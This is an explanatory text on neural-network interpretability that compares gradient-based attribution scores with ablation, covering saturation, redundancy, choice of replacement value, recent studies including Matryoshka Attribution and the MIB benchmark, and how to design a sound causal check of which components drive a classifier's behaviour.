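The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the effect of removal is the change in output when we switch a unit off. A unit is necessary if the output disappears without it, and sufficient if the output remains when only that unit stays on. In the "either" network, A's gradient is zero even though A is sufficient, and A is not necessary. In the "both" network, A is necessary but not sufficient.

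None of these measurements describes what A computes. The table would be the same whether A detected ears or whiskers.

### Saturation

An output is saturated when it is so close to its limit that small changes to its input hardly affect it. For example, a two-class logistic regression with a single weight of 5 and an input of 1 gives class 1 a probability of 0.9933. If class 1 is correct, the loss is only 0.007 and its gradient with respect to the weight is $-0.0067$. Removing the weight lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.686.

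Gradient times weight predicts a rise in loss of 0.033, about a twentieth of the actual rise. The Fisher pruning score is little better at 0.083, because the curvature also shrinks as confidence grows. Together, the two terms predict only 0.117.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline and the current value. For a weight $w$ with baseline $w_0$, the score is

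$$\mathrm{IG}=(w-w_0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w_0+t(w-w_0)}dt.$$

With one weight, this score equals the change in loss between the baseline and the current value, here $-0.686$. With several weights moving together, their scores add up to the total change. Programs approximate the integral with a sum. In this example, ten steps, at $t=0.1,0.2,\dots,1$, give a magnitude of 0.568, and 100 steps give 0.674, because the coarser sum misses more of the steep stretch near zero.

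However, integrated gradients can't separate necessity from sufficiency. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, each unit scores 0.5 in the "either" network and in the "both" network.

Differentiating the logit instead of the loss also helps. In the example, gradient times weight is then 5, which is exactly how much removing the weight changes the logit. But this fixes saturation only at the output, and units inside a network can saturate too.

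### Redundancy

In the "either" network, removing A or B alone has no effect, so ablating one unit at a time misses them both, just as the gradient does. Only removing both together shows that the output depends on them. Single removals can also lead us to overestimate the damage, as in the two-weight example, where removing both weights did less harm than the single removals suggested.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a form of redundancy built into attention, called "attention self-repair". A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so if it stops attending to one token it attends more to the others. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the tokens carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.99. The gradient with respect to the first token's attention score, the number that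 goes into the softmax, is

$$0.495\times(1-0.99)\approx0.005.$$

Removing the first token only lowers the output to 0.98, because the second takes over. Removing both lowers it to 0.

That paper's method, GIM, calculates the softmax gradient as if the head spread its attention more evenly. This approximates the effect of changing several attention scores at once. At GIM's usual softmax temperature of 2, the gradient in this example triples to 0.015.

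### The choice of replacement value

Removing a component means replacing its value with another, and the effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit adds its activation directly to a logit. Its activation is 4 on the picture whose output we want to explain, 3.8 on average, and 1 on a similar picture from another class. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 4, using the average lowers it by 0.2, and using the value from the other picture lowers it by 3.

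All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing the unit's value with zero tests its whole contribution, though this may put the network in a state that never occurs with real inputs. Replacing it with the average tests only what is unusual about this picture, and replacing it with the value from the other picture tests what distinguishes the two. Gradient times weight assumes the weight is replaced with zero. For any other value $w'$, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is $-g(w-w')$.

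### Gradient size against ablation in small transformers

*The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) compares the size of each component's gradient with the effect of removing that component. Ye trained four-layer transformers on two tasks, reversing a list of numbers and sorting one. Each layer had four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven.

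For each component, Ye averaged the size of the loss gradient over 50 batches of test lists. Ye then replaced the component's output with its average value and recorded how far accuracy fell, counting a list as correct only if every number was in place. Across ten random starting points per task, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting, where it ranged from $-0.11$ to 0.73.

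Ye calls a component a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places higher by ablation than by gradient, and a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places lower. The ten sorting models contained 33 Heroes and 36 Bloats. If the two rankings of each model's 20 components were unrelated, the ten models would contain about 52 of each, so gradient size still predicted the ablation ranking better than chance.

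In the most striking result, removing two Heroes cut one sorting model's accuracy from 65% to 33%, while removing two Bloats instead raised it to 68.5%. But this model had the lowest correlation of the ten. Ye also used the ablation results to select Heroes, so removing them tends to do damage by construction. In one of the reversal models, removing two Bloats cut accuracy from 35.5% to 8.5%.

Ye also removed Bloats from nine of the sorting models and tested them on lists of familiar length. Accuracy changed by less than 10 points in eight models but fell by 39 points in the ninth, so a high gradient alone didn't show whether a component could be removed safely.

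Ye lists Molchanov and colleagues' 2017 method among those that the results call into question, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Ye's score leaves out the activation or weight that the Taylor and Fisher pruning scores include. A matching estimate for this ablation would multiply the gradient by the difference between the activation and its average.

The difference in size between heads and MLPs also distorts the comparison. Ye measured the gradient over 4,096 weights for each head and 65,536 for each MLP. If every weight had a gradient of the same size, an MLP would score four times as high as a head.

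Ye suggests that gradients reflect what reduces the training loss rather than what the model needs for unfamiliar lists. But the gradients in this experiment came from the unfamiliar lists themselves, after training had finished, so a mismatch between training and test data can't be the whole explanation. The study shows that raw gradient size can be a poor predictor of the effect of removal, but it doesn't refute the Taylor or Fisher pruning scores, which earlier experiments compared with measured losses on more familiar data.

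### Layers that matter and layers that change

Evidence from larger models is more favourable to gradient-based scores. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured each layer's necessity, which is the rise in loss when the model skips the layer, and its plasticity, which is how much its weights change during fine-tuning. In transformers, gradient-based rankings agreed more closely with necessity than with plasticity.

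The two properties were negatively correlated in every transformer tested with up to 14 billion parameters. Early layers tended to be the most necessary, and late layers changed the most. The correlation weakened but didn't reverse when Abbes and colleagues left out the first layer, whose removal is especially harmful. In two larger transformers, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation was close to zero.

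The relationship between how much fine-tuning changed a layer and how much damage skipping it caused was positive in Mamba-style models, which carry information along a sequence in a running state instead of using attention. In Zamba2, which combines the two designs, attention blocks make up 16.7% of the layers and received 36.3% of the fine-tuning changes, but accounted for only 10.4% of the total damage from skipping layers. Someone who used fine-tuning changes to find the layers behind an existing ability would pick the wrong layers in many transformers.

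### Learning a ranking with nested masks

Scores for single components can't account for every interaction, and testing all combinations of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of components by masking many at once. The paper applies the method to pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as two sentences in which a different person receives a gift.

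Each component $i$ has a score $s_i$, initially zero. At every training step, the method draws a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep, and gives each component a mask

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c_k$ is the number that makes the masks add up to $k$. The component then outputs

$$\alpha_ih_i+(1-\alpha_i)h_i',$$

where $h_i$ is the value it computes on the original input and $h_i'$ is its value on the other input. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving the original answer, while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

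For three components with scores of 2, 0 and $-2$, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask but never changes their order, so the components kept at a small budget are also kept at a larger one. The method is named after Russian dolls because these sets nest in the same way.

The method's first step turns out to be a familiar gradient score. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a mask is

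$$I_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i^*}\,(h_i-h_i'),$$

where $h_i^*$ is the component's blended output. This is input-times-gradient, the same product as in the Taylor score but with $h_i'$ as the replacement value instead of zero. Raising one score also lowers $c_k$, because the masks must still add up to $k$, and this slightly lowers all the other masks. Including that effect gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,(I_i-\bar I),$$

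where $\bar I$ is an average of $I$ over the components, weighted by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. At the start, every mask equals $t=k/N$ for $N$ components. The first gradient is therefore input-times-gradient minus its average, multiplied by $t(1-t)$. It differs from the usual score in that Arora and colleagues calculate it in a partly masked network, not in the original one.

Averaging over random budgets means averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1, the path that integrated gradients uses. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients minus their average, with the most weight on the middle of the path. The error is of order $1/N$. The method differs from integrated gradients in the later steps, because the masks then differ and each component's gradient depends on which others the network is likely to keep.

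This result doesn't carry over fully to Adam, the training algorithm used for the main results. Adam's first step is proportional to $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, gradients of 0.001 and 0.0001 produce equally large steps, so only a gradient's sign affects its step. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the larger gradient produces a step about nine times as large.

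### Results on the benchmark

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether a method has found the components that produce a behaviour. Its 12 combinations of task and language model include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out who receives something in a sentence. The test keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components, gives the rest their values from the other input, and measures $D_k$, how far the logit of the original answer exceeds that of the other answer. Faithfulness is then

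$$\frac{D_k-D_0}{D_N-D_0},$$

which is 0 with every component replaced and 1 with none replaced. The benchmark score is the area under this curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking gets about 0.25.

Arora and colleagues add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the original answer and gives small sets more weight. The table shows averages on the validation data for rankings of attention heads and MLPs.

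| Method | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Replacing one component in the original run | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Restoring one component in the other run | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Matryoshka, without learning | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The poor result for input-times-gradient shows how much a single local gradient can miss. Integrated gradients scored 0.82 with only five steps, and increasing the number of steps from ten to 30 did not improve the score further.

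Direct interventions measure real causal effects, but they did worse than integrated gradients, probably because they test components one at a time while the benchmark tests sets. Replacing one component at a time misses components that have a backup, as in the "either" network. Restoring one at a time misses components that only work together, as in the "both" network. The restoring method scored barely better than a random ranking. In GPT-2, for example, earlier research had identified one attention head as part of the mechanism for naming the recipient. Matryoshka ranked this head highly, but integrated gradients and direct interventions ranked it among the lowest.

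Matryoshka's large lead in the benchmark score doesn't mean that it reproduces the model more faithfully. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because replacing components that favour the other answer raises the logit difference between the original answer and the other one above its value in the full model. Matryoshka trains its ranking to maximise this difference. When Arora and colleagues trained it with a KL loss instead, on a related set of ten tasks, the score fell from 1.67 to 0.98 but compactness stayed at 0.52. In the table above, Matryoshka's compactness nearly equals that of integrated gradients.

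The pattern is stronger when the ranking covers connections between components. Matryoshka scored 6.59 on the benchmark, against 1.61 for integrated gradients, but its compactness was lower, at 0.83 against 0.94. Drawing small budgets more often during training raised its compactness to about 0.92.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right neurons. Earlier interventions had located MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are important for four tasks, including addition and calculations with months. With a tiny $\epsilon$, Matryoshka beat integrated gradients on the benchmark score for these tasks, yet it found the known neurons no more often than chance. With $\epsilon=0.01$ or plain gradient descent, it found them at least as well as integrated gradients.

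Arora and colleagues also trained rankings for the opposite test, which replaces the highest-ranked components and keeps the rest. Each ranking did best on the test it was trained for, so a ranking of the components that are sufficient for a behaviour may not be the best way to find those that are necessary for it.

The replacement value also mattered. When Arora and colleagues replaced components with zero instead of their values from the other input, some of the best gradient methods did much worse.

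### The case for gradient scores

Gradient scores are fast to compute because one backward pass covers every component and parameter, whereas direct interventions need a separate forward pass for each. On the benchmark, direct interventions took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task. Input-times-gradient took 100 to 1,000 backward passes, and integrated gradients with ten steps took 1,000 to 10,000. Testing all 8 billion parameters of a language model one by one would take 8 billion forward passes per example.

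It therefore makes sense to rank components by gradient and then test the leading candidates by intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, recommends this combination. It describes gradients as a local approximation to an intervention, not as proof of causal necessity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark uses 1,057 components (1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the input). Testing the 50 highest-ranked components and 50 others takes 100 interventions per example instead of 1,057.

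The "50 others" are important because testing only high-scoring components can reveal false alarms but not the components that the score missed. Saturation and redundancy both produce low scores for components that matter, and a sample from the bottom of the ranking shows how often this happens. When many components back each other up, we also need to remove several at once to detect their effect.

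Matryoshka is also a reason to keep using gradients. It needed only 500 backward passes per task for the results in the table, because it uses gradients to improve a ranking under interventions instead of taking the ranking from a single gradient. These experiments rank activations, though, so they don't show how well the same approach would rank individual weights.

### What a sound check contains

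To test a claim that 20 filters cause a classifier to label sharks as killer whales, a researcher should first choose what to measure, such as the difference between the two logits, and what value to substitute for the filters' weights or activations. The ranking should estimate the effect of that same substitution, so its scores should include the weight or activation and keep their sign. The test should use different images from those used to make the ranking.

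The researcher then removes the 20 filters one at a time and together, and compares the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. As controls, the researcher should run the same test on some low-ranked filters and on random filters from the same layers with weights and activations of similar size. Repeating the test with a second replacement value would show whether the result depends on the value used. Removing the filters only tests whether they are necessary, so a test of whether they are sufficient would keep them and replace the rest.

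The effect should also be specific. If the network can no longer recognise dogs or cars, the filters may be essential to vision in general and have little to do with confusing sharks and killer whales. Results should hold across samples of images. If the claim is about a kind of network rather than one trained copy, they should also hold across training runs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods which filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well in the benchmark's 2025 competition.

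Filters that pass all these tests still need a description, and it should predict the network's behaviour on new pictures. If the filters are said to detect boats near an animal, adding a boat should activate them and raise the killer-whale logit, while adding a similar-looking rock should not. Holding the filters' activations at their values from the original picture while adding the boat should remove most of the rise.
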